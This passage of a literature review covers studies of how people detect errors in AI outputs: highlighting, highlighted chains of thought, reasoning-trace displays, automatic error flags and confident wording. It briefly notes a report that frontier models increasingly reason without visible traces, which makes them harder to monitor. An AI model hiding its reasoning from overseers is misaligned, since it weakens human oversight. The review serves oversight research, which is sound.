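Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, varied the quality of highlights. Crowdworkers answered a question about each of several research abstracts or Amazon reviews, such as whether a study involved people aged 60 or over. One group saw plain text. In four other groups, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts had useful highlights, and the rest had irrelevant or misleading ones. A sixth group saw several people's highlights combined, with a stronger colour where more people had marked the same words. The researchers told workers only that the highlights might help.

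In the main experiment, 1,337 workers made 14,085 judgements. The table gives median accuracy and decision time. The last column shows the fastest of the five highlighted versions.

| Question | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, all highlights useful | Time, plain text | Time, fastest highlighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the study involve older adults? | 67% | 78% | 12.8 s | 12.4 s (combined) |
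| Does it involve technology for online social contact? | 67% | 67% | 32.5 s | 18.5 s (0% useful) |
| Is the review about a book? | 94% | 94% | 15.6 s | 9.5 s (100% useful) |

No group shown highlights was significantly more accurate than the group shown plain text. On the first question, the differences between groups, including the rise from 67% to 78%, could easily be due to chance. Poor highlights did lower accuracy. On the technology question, workers with no useful highlights did significantly worse than workers whose highlights were all useful. On the book question, the group with 33% useful highlights did worse than every other group.

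Results on the technology question suggest that misleading highlights can do a lot of harm. Ramírez and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant abstracts that workers found with the share of their "yes" answers that were right. F1 was 0.72 without highlights and at most 0.74 with good ones. On abstracts with misleading highlights, it was 0.33, 0.18 and 0.55 in the groups where 0%, 33% and 66% of highlights were useful. Some of these abstracts may have been hard to judge anyway, since many of the highlights came from earlier workers justifying their own answers.

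Highlights cut the median decision time by about two fifths on two of the three questions. The fastest group on the technology question, however, had no useful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlighted passages and look elsewhere. That would save time only if they used the highlights to decide what to skip. They may also have stopped trying.

Workers were probably skimming even without highlights. The shortest abstracts had about 100 words, which most people need around 25 seconds to read, but the median decision about older adults took less than 13 seconds. Long texts were more than three times as long as short ones, yet workers typically spent only one to five seconds more on them. Highlights gave these workers a different way to skim, so the results provide little evidence about people who would otherwise read everything.

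In a second experiment, workers faced longer pages or longer sessions, and 83% of the highlights were useful. Highlighting cut decision time by 44% with longer pages and 34% with longer sessions, while median accuracy stayed at 67%. With the longer pages, 23% of the workers assigned to plain text took on the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. The workers who read plain text may therefore have been more committed, which could have hidden a benefit of highlighting.

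The researchers also tried software-generated highlights, but these didn't improve accuracy either. Between 18% and 62% of them were useful. One program searched for a passage that answered the question and often picked one even when the abstract contained nothing relevant. A tool that must always highlight something could still mislead people this way, even though language models have improved greatly since 2019.

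*Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting*, a companion paper, makes the individual judgements public. Other researchers could use them to calculate error detection and false alarm rates for each kind of highlight.

### Highlights in privacy policies

*Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies* (Wilson et al., 2016) tested highlighting on longer texts. Crowdworkers answered nine questions about a website's privacy policy, such as whether the site shares users' financial information. The policies in the wider dataset averaged 41 paragraphs. For each question, software highlighted the five or ten paragraphs most likely to be relevant, and buttons let workers jump between them.

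The researchers later found mistakes in their analysis. Their corrigendum withdrew a claim that highlights made the task feel easier, and *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale* (Wilson and colleagues, 2018) gives the corrected results:

| | No highlights | Ten paragraphs | Five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched skilled annotators | 63 of 64 | 64 of 66 | 61 of 63 |
| Median time per policy | 19 min 14 s | 18 min 21 s | 16 min 40 s |

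Neither accuracy nor time differed clearly between groups. This is mildly reassuring, because people should have given more wrong answers if they had a strong tendency to miss text outside the highlights. But the researchers scored a question only when at least 80% of the crowdworkers gave the same answer, so the group's answer would still have counted as correct if one or two workers in ten had relied on the highlights and missed something. The plain-text answers also came from an earlier round of the study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to that group.

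The highlights were unusually good. The five highlighted paragraphs made up about an eighth of an average policy but included 91% of the paragraphs that skilled annotators had relied on. Under the simple model of marked and unmarked errors given earlier, highlights with that coverage should help.

Nearly half of the workers who saw highlights said they always read some of the other text. Slightly more than half said they read it only if the highlighted paragraphs didn't contain the answer, so they could miss an exception further down in a policy. For example, if a promise never to sell personal data appeared in a highlighted paragraph, a reader who accepted it as the answer would have no reason to keep reading.

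### Highlighted facts in wrong AI answers

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlighting on AI answers they knew to be right or wrong. In a highlighted chain of thought, or HoT, an AI model repeats the question and tags its key facts, then writes out its reasoning and tags each place where it uses one of them. The facts appear in colour in both the question and the answer, so the reader can trace one to the other.

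The researchers chose 60 right and 60 wrong responses to arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions. They made a plain version of each by removing the tags, so the wording stayed the same. They randomly assigned each of 63 students to see either highlighted or plain responses, and each student judged ten responses as right or wrong. Students had two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

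The first three rows below are the reported results. The others follow from them, using the formulas for sensitivity and response bias given earlier.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Accuracy on right answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers (error detection rate) | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| False alarm rate | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
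| Response bias (c) | +0.11 | +0.45 |

Students with highlights worked about a quarter faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. They were also less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so greater trust was not the only change.

Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how this can happen. One question was about how many field goals a football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. There were three in the passage, but the model left the third unhighlighted and answered "two". In another case the model highlighted the right facts but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours showed where the numbers came from, but a student still had to check the multiplication.

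The drop in accuracy on wrong answers is better supported than the rise on right ones. Accuracy varied widely between students. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations between students, and the two groups were about equal in size, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors and the rise is only 0.9, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

The sensitivity figures are calculated from group averages, which can give a different result from averaging each student's own sensitivity. Accuracy on wrong answers varied more among students with highlights, so using group averages may explain part of the fall in sensitivity from 1.39 to 1.14.

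Timeouts also complicate the results. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student's verdict as "incorrect" because the student had failed to verify the answer. This raises both the error detection rate and the false alarm rate, and probably affected the slower plain-text group more.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of plain judgements and 5% of highlighted ones timed out, with no difference between right and wrong answers. Without those judgements, the false alarm rate would be about 12% for plain answers and 11% for highlighted ones, and the detection rate would be about 69% and 52%, respectively. Most of the gain on right answers would disappear, but the loss on wrong ones would remain.

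### When most answers are right

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help in practice because AI models are right much more often than they are wrong. They estimate a person's accuracy on a whole dataset with this formula:

P = M × H₁ + (1 − M) × H₂

Highlights raise people's accuracy by 5.7 points when the model's answer is right and lower it by 17.4 points when the answer is wrong. They therefore raise overall accuracy only if the model gets fewer than about 25% of answers wrong (5.7 / (5.7 + 17.4)).

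Models met that condition on most of the 17 datasets the researchers applied the formula to, and the estimated gain averaged 3.3 points. The clearest exception was SpartQA, a set of questions about where objects are. The models got 28% to 41% of these wrong even with the highlighting prompt, and the estimate fell by about two points on average.

Part of the estimated gain comes from better answers instead of better checking. Asking a model to tag facts also makes its answers more accurate, and the researchers used this higher model accuracy when they estimated human accuracy with highlights. On one set of algebra problems, a Google model's accuracy rose from 81% to 96%, and estimated human accuracy rose by 5.8 points. With model accuracy held at 81%, the gain would have been 1.4 points. The smaller figure is the relevant one for adding highlights to answers that already exist.

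Raters whose job is to find errors can become more accurate overall while catching fewer errors, as in the earlier example with summaries. The table applies the students' rates to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and assumes that the average times would stay the same.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 72 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28 | 45 |
| Right answers rejected | 191 | 140 |
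| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| Total checking time | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

Highlights raise overall accuracy by about three points but also increase missed errors by about 60%. A rater who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would be 90% accurate, which is better than either group, but would catch no errors.

In this example, highlights prevent readers from rejecting about 51 right answers but cause them to miss about 17 more errors. Plain text is therefore better if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right answer. That could easily be true for a legal deadline or a drug dose, but it is less likely if a second person reviews every accepted answer.

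Because highlights save time, both groups would catch about 4.2 errors per hour. A team with more answers than it could ever check would therefore find as many errors with highlights as without. But with highlights it would also pass more errors on, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 3.8% to 5.6%. This would matter to a developer who trains a model on the accepted answers.

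Nguyen and colleagues report the two accuracy figures separately because an average could mislead. They also warn that highlighted evidence may create a false sense of reliability, especially in medicine, law and finance.

### Highlights that flag doubt

The colours in HoT mark facts that the model used, whether or not it used them correctly. Other highlights mark text that is more likely than the rest to be wrong. They give people a reason to check a passage, but they are useful only if the errors are in the highlighted text.

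Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to find out which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, people using an AI search tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using an ordinary search engine. The last choice involved a car whose cargo space the AI tool often got wrong. For that choice, 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Nobody who received a wrong AI answer asked a second question to check it.

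The second experiment tested whether highlighting would change this. All 120 participants used the AI tool, but some saw a red highlight on any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw green highlights on the remaining measurements. On the choice where the tool tended to be wrong, accuracy was:

- 26% without highlights
- 53% with red highlights
- 58% with red and green highlights

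The highlights seem to have made people check selectively. Among participants who first asked the tool for a full comparison, 5 of 24 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question when the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did when it was wrong. Without highlights, 2 of 19 did. Accuracy on the easier choices stayed high in all three groups, so there was no sign of general suspicion, which would have caused more false alarms.

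The experiment's design favoured the highlights, however. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the difficult choice. The tool was therefore likely to show low confidence when it was wrong, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right number. In ordinary use, a model may be confident and wrong, and may repeat its mistake. A green highlight on a wrong number could then do the same harm as HoT's colours, but this experiment could not test that. Even with the highlights, more than 40% of participants made the wrong choice.

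Whether highlights help can depend on how they are chosen. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct AI-written code. Highlighting the pieces of code to which the AI had given the lowest probability gave no benefit over showing the code without highlights. When the interface instead highlighted the pieces that programmers were most likely to change, participants finished faster and made more targeted edits.

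Low probability is a poor guide to mistakes in code because a model often has many acceptable options, such as several suitable names for a function. In one of the researchers' examples, the probability highlights marked an acceptable function name, while the error was a "1" that should have been "−1". A car's cargo space has only one correct value, so a low probability is more likely to mean that the model's answer is wrong. This may be why similar highlights worked for Spatharioti and colleagues.

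The successful code highlights would also be hard to reproduce, because the researchers had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same code and then based the highlights on their changes. The result shows that well-placed highlights can help, but a developer who already had several people's corrections would have less need for another rater. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a more general system on records of how programmers edit AI-written code.

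Every piece of AI-written code in the experiment contained errors, so the experiment could not test whether highlights make programmers change correct code. Such an effect would matter to a rater who has to judge good responses as well as bad ones.

Based on these results, highlighting dates that are probably wrong seems more useful for pairwise comparisons than highlighting dates that appear in the prompt or a source. Highlighting differences between the responses falls between the two, since only some differences involve an error.

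### A short explanation in place of the evidence

People read least when a summary replaces the evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements meant to fool others, so they were hard to judge without help.

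One group saw only the claim. A second saw ten Wikipedia passages averaging 188 words each, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages. A fourth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the passages and the single explanation together.

Overall accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation took 1.0 minute per claim and the passages 2.5, so it seemed to save 60% of the time at no cost. The picture changes when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, as it did for 78% of the claims:

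| What people saw | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they didn't notice the errors. Their overall accuracy was 74%, compared with the 78% they would have reached by copying ChatGPT's verdict every time.

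The tradeoff resembles the one in HoT. Compared with the passages, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. With effects of that size, the explanation raises overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is wrong on fewer than about 30% of claims. ChatGPT was wrong on 22%, so the harm did not show in the average. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same passages, but that alone would not help readers spot the remaining ones.

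In about 41% of the cases where people caught a wrong explanation, they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died and been buried, then gave details that supported the claim. Readers would not have had this clue if the explanation had been consistent but contained one wrong fact.

Arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. ChatGPT could make a convincing case for a false claim by inventing a detail, such as a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings. Interfaces that give raters an AI-written list of points in favour of each response run the same risk, because the list could be balanced and still contain errors.

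Adding the passages back did not clearly solve the problem. People who had both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read some of the evidence. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. That difference is uncertain with 16 people in each group, but there is no sign here that access to the full text protects people from a misleading summary.

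The interface also highlighted keywords in the passages. One participant, who had judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, wrote, "I made the judgment by summarizing the highlighted areas in the passages." That worked because the highlighted areas happened to contain enough of the evidence.

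## Reasoning trace displays tested for error detection

A reasoning trace can reveal how a model reached a wrong answer, but traces are often too long for people to read in full. Designers have tried splitting them into steps, drawing them as graphs, folding them behind summaries and flagging doubtful sentences. Few researchers have tested these displays with planted errors. In the most encouraging test, students found the wrong step in a solution 85% of the time with a graph and 66% with plain text. However, the solutions had only four to seven steps, and none of the displays replaced steps with a summary.

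### The same steps in four displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Each student used one of four displays:

- The plain display gave the steps as ordinary paragraphs, followed by the answer.
- The stepwise display showed one step at a time, with buttons for going forward and back.
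- The code-like display turned each step into a line that resembled a computer program and set or updated a named quantity.
- The graph drew each quantity as a box and each operation as a line between boxes, running from left to right.

The last three displays also put the question and a short list of its key numbers beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

The planted errors came from an existing dataset in which each faulty solution has a labelled wrong step. The nine error types included arithmetic slips, missing steps, invented facts and faulty unit conversions. A language model tagged the facts, calculations and wrong step in each solution. A second model call then put the tagged material into a fixed template for each display, so that all four would present the same reasoning.

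Every student judged ten solutions. One was right, and the other nine each contained a different type of error. Students who called a solution wrong also had to type in the number of the faulty step.

| | Plain text | Stepwise | Code-like | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

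All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, though the stepwise display's results were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The three did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy. No two displays differed significantly in time, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of them saves time.

### When nine explanations in ten are wrong

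A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have been correct 90% of the time, which is higher than any group's average. Zhou and colleagues describe the 85.6% as an error detection rate, but that figure includes verdicts on the one right solution.

The share of errors that students caught can be estimated within limits from their average scores. With plain text, students gave 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten on average. If they always accepted the one correct solution, they caught 6.35 of the nine errors, or 71%. If they always rejected it, they caught 7.35, or 82%. The same calculation for the graph gives between 84% and 95%. The error detection rate was therefore at least two percentage points higher with the graph, and 13 points higher if the false alarm rate was the same for both formats.

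It is hard to tell whether the false alarm rate stayed the same, because each student judged only one right solution, giving about 31 such judgements per display. With so few right solutions, an interface that made people suspicious of everything would have scored very well in this experiment.

The score for finding the wrong step is harder to inflate, because a random guess among four to seven steps is right at most a quarter of the time. The graph's 19-point lead on this measure is the best evidence that students followed the reasoning better and did not just become more suspicious. Steps are probably also easier to tell apart and number in a graph than in paragraphs, which may explain part of the lead.

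Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by ranking all their scores together, to check whether the four groups differed. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for correct verdicts, for finding the wrong step and for time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The result for time is the least believable, because the averages differed by seven seconds at most and the standard deviations were between 36 and 41 seconds. The comparisons between pairs of displays have separate values for the two accuracy measures, so the main finding doesn't depend on the repeated figure.

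Zhou and colleagues say they accepted the lopsided mix because a balanced one would have needed 18 solutions to cover all nine error types, which would have tired the students. They could have used fewer types. The mix also matters beyond the scoring, because students who met one error after another had good reason to keep looking, whereas a rater who has just read twenty sound answers may not.

The experiment also doesn't show which feature helped, since the interactive displays added a list of key numbers, a new layout and colours together. The colours resemble those in HoT, the highlighting method that made students miss more wrong answers. The other features may have made up for any such effect, or it may have mattered less when nearly everything was wrong.

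### Changing the reasoning as well as the layout

A later experiment favoured plain text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people output from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. They planted a calculation error or a false premise in some traces and left the others correct. In the table, "wrong step found" covers only traces with a planted error, and the last column is the share of participants who liked that format best overall.

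| Format | False alarm rate | Wrong step found | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Plain steps, with the share of repeated attempts that agreed | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

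Plain steps had the fewest false alarms and the best score for finding errors, but slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. Participants most often chose the format with smaller questions as the best for pinpointing errors. It ranked second on that measure but had the most false alarms.

These percentages come from small numbers of judgements. The false alarm rates would fit two false alarms in 26 judgements for plain steps and five in 24 for smaller questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between plain steps and the plan in finding the wrong step is much larger and less likely to be chance.

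Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. Someone who had just read a correct version could catch the error in the next one by noticing that the two were inconsistent. This made the task a little like a pairwise comparison, but probably also made errors easier to find than in a single trace.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the model wrote different text, and they acknowledge that length, wording and detail may explain some of the differences. The results suggest that a clear layout can help people check a given set of steps, while asking a model for more elaborate structure may give them more to misread. Both experiments used very short traces, averaging fewer than four steps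 in the later one.

As with the highlighting tools, the fact that people like a display is only weak evidence that it helps them. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people's opinions improved but their performance did not.

### Summaries that open on a click

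Traces from reasoning models can run to thousands of words, so a display that shows every step may not be practical. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, built a display that starts with summaries. Their software, ReTrace, splits a trace at its line breaks and numbers the pieces. Another AI model then sorts them, in order, into four phases:

1. defining the problem
2. working out a first solution
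3. checking and refining it
4. deciding on the final answer

Each phase contains smaller groups with labels such as "Correction" or "Try Alternative". The model writes a very short summary of each phase and group. The reader first sees the phase summaries. Clicking a phase opens its group summaries, and clicking a group opens the original text. One layout shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen. The other shows them on a timeline, where wider sections have more steps.

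If the trace for the Golden Gate Bridge contained the word "probably" beside a guessed date, a reader might have to click twice to see it. The summaries may also include assurances that the reasoning is sound. In one published example, the summary of the checking phase contains the claim that the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". The answer was right in that case, but a reader who saw the same words above a careless check would have little reason to open it.

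Felder and colleagues tested the two layouts on 18 people. Each person examined three traces, one as raw text and one in each layout, and answered nine questions about each. The traces came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and covered a maths problem, a logic puzzle and a question about a historical text. The researchers reported medians for workload, ease and the quality of participants' own summaries.

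| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's summary of the strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The blocks significantly reduced workload compared with raw text, and participants rated the timeline significantly easier. Time did not differ significantly. When participants estimated how much of a trace the model had spent on checking, their typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but ReTrace displayed that share, so they only had to read it off.

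The study almost certainly can't measure error detection. Felder and colleagues do not report that any of the three final answers was wrong, and one participant said the model had already solved the problem by the end of the second phase in all three tasks. If all three answers were right, the four mistaken verdicts were all false alarms, and anyone who accepted every answer without reading would have scored perfectly. The study therefore supports using ReTrace to understand what a model did, but not to check whether the model was right.

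In an earlier trial with four experts, one described reading the summaries first and said, "I would just not click the other small boxes." A reader who does this could miss an error in the text they skip. A participant in the main study said of raw traces, "I just give up on reading it." A summary may help this reader, who might otherwise read nothing.

It can be sensible to skip much of a trace. Checking and refinement made up 88% of the steps in the trace about the historical text, and several participants noticed how often the model repeated itself. But the summary of a repeated check can be very similar to the summary of a check that exposes a mistake.

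### Automatic error flags

Chen and colleagues, who surveyed how chat products show reasoning, also built ReasonDiag, a display that marks suspect sentences in red and draws lines from each one to the later steps that depend on it. The reader can click a red sentence to see why the software flagged it, and the original trace stays available alongside.

The software splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to pick out those that make a checkable claim. For each claim, it identifies the earlier sentences the claim relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims. For logical steps, it translates the claim and its premises into formulas and gives them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can be true together.

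The designers chose to have the software flag too much rather than too little. It marks a claim as an error if web sources conflict or the search finds nothing. It also flags steps that rest on unstated assumptions, which are common in sound arguments.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had people label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. The table compares ReasonDiag with a simple prompt that asks GPT-5 whether each sentence is wrong. Recall is the share of errors the software flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 combines the two, and all figures are averages across the traces.

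| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Simple GPT-5 prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

At these average rates, ReasonDiag would flag eight errors in a trace with ten, along with about 18 correct sentences. The simple prompt would flag between six and seven errors and about nine correct sentences. Results varied a lot between traces. In one with 154 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught every error, but only about one flag in twenty was right. When ReasonDiag wrongly flags a step, it can also flag later steps that depend on that one, which accounts for about 44% of the false flags.

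Chen and colleagues argue that missing an error is worse than flagging a correct step, because users can check a short list of flagged steps but would have to search the whole trace for an unflagged error. This is reasonable as long as people check the flags and don't treat the remaining text as safe. About a fifth of the errors have no flag, and in the visual search experiments by Moher and colleagues, good marks made people miss more of the unmarked targets. ReasonDiag's many false flags could help if they stop people from trusting the flags too much, but they could also teach people to ignore them.

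Before building the tool, the researchers surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who reviewed a faulty trace. They already read selectively. One first checked whether the plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several complained that the trace was too long or that they couldn't connect conclusions to their premises.

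Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and gave interviews. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. A mathematics student followed the red lines back through a 97-step trace to a digit that the model had not reduced after borrowing from it. Another participant noticed that the model had given a baseball statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established.

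Chen and colleagues conclude that ReasonDiag helps people find errors more effectively than plain text does, but their evaluation interviews did not compare the two, and the published results don't include how many errors participants found or missed. Participants also found dense graphs hard to follow, and one said it became impossible to see which steps the lines connected. The graph that worked for seven-step maths solutions may therefore not work for a hundred steps.

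### Agreement and confident wording

People may not look closely at a trace if they already like the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 800 participants. Each saw one picture of a social situation, a short description and an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

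For each situation, the researchers also prepared one version with the verdict labeled correct in an existing dataset and one with the opposite verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and the table shows how many said it did.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the dataset | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
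| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported errors much more often when the verdict was unpopular, whether or not the reasoning contained an error. Averaged over the three types of error, the detection rate was 46% for popular verdicts and 69% for unpopular ones. Combined with the false alarm rates in the first row, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 for popular verdicts and 1.1 for unpopular ones. Response bias (c) falls from +0.93 to +0.05.

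An unwelcome verdict therefore made people much more willing to report an error, but there was no sign that it made them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Sensitivity appeared to fall, but this is uncertain because each cell of the table represents only about 100 people. Some participants may also have considered the verdict itself to be the error. If so, not all of the 27% were false alarms in the usual sense.

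People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and agreement correlated strongly with trust (+0.82). Park and colleagues note that this doesn't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. Noticing an error could equally lead people to agree less.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater who already prefers response A might excuse a weak step in A's trace and reject a similar one in B's. If so, opening the traces would mostly strengthen that preference. Asking raters to check the reasoning before they see the answers might reduce this effect, but the experiment did not include that order.

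The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Some participants read hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), some read neutral wording, and others read confident wording ("definitely", "obvious"). Participants reported errors 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral and 40.5% with confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But the average for flawed reasoning was 58% across the three types of error, so the three percentages are too low to cover flawed reasoning alone. They appear to include sound reasoning too, which means confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as detection. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that at least some of it was a loss of detection.

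If confident wording has this effect, a summary that drops a word like "probably" removes one clue and may also make readers less likely to notice others.

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Overall, 39% of participants reported them, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step leaves no text for the reader to point to. Many people may also have thought the step was too obvious to mention. If readers overlook most missing steps when they can see the whole of a short argument, they are unlikely to notice that a summary has left a step out.

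Park and colleagues chose moral judgements about pictures partly as a kind of worst case, because readers can't look up the answers as they can for dates and calculations. Participants answered only yes or no, so some who reported an error may have had the wrong passage in mind.

### Hiding or shortening the trace

The closest test of hidden and shortened traces measured over-reliance without planting errors. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which of 40 imaginary job candidates to hire. For each candidate, participants decided alone, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

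One group saw only a spinning symbol and the words "AI is thinking". A second group saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw that line followed by two more. Both reasoning displays showed a tidied form of the model's trace, not the raw text.

For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality would fit. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, which was the most important of the three.

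| | Hidden | Brief | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when participants knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to the AI more, even when they knew the AI lacked something important. They also gained less from their extra information. Cutting the reasoning to about a third of its length did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

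The researchers say reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. This left less room for improvement in the second half, which partly explains the smaller gain. The higher rate of agreement in the second half is clearer evidence of over-reliance.

A rater can be in a similar position. A lawyer might know the right deadline for a deposit claim when the chatbot doesn't, yet a fluent explanation of the wrong deadline might still persuade the lawyer. But even careful reading would not have exposed a mistake in this experiment, because the AI's reasoning was sensible given the information it had. A trace with a visible mistake could instead make people more sceptical.

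In the study by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, students judged maths answers about equally well with and without the reasoning, but the study did not test a summarised version. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared hidden, summarised and raw traces on answers with known errors. The most useful experiment would plant some errors that the summary includes and others that it leaves out, then record whether people open the raw trace.

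No display can show reasoning that the model did not write down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

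## Annotation studies that judge text piece by piece

Several researchers who evaluate AI-written summaries and translations have had annotators judge similar or identical material both as whole texts and in pieces. Annotators usually score small pieces more consistently, but they can still miss errors, and some errors can't be seen when a sentence appears alone. Keeping the whole text on the screen while people judge each sentence avoids much of this problem, but it saves little or no reading.

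### Summaries judged clause by clause

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. People judged long summaries in only 44 of these papers, and in 37 of those they judged each summary as a whole. *LongEval* compared this method with judging summaries piece by piece, using 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers.

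In the whole-text method, three people rated how faithful each summary was to its source. In the piecewise method, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into roughly clause-sized pieces, and three people marked each piece as faithful or not. A summary's score was the share of its pieces marked faithful. The table shows the standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

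| | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

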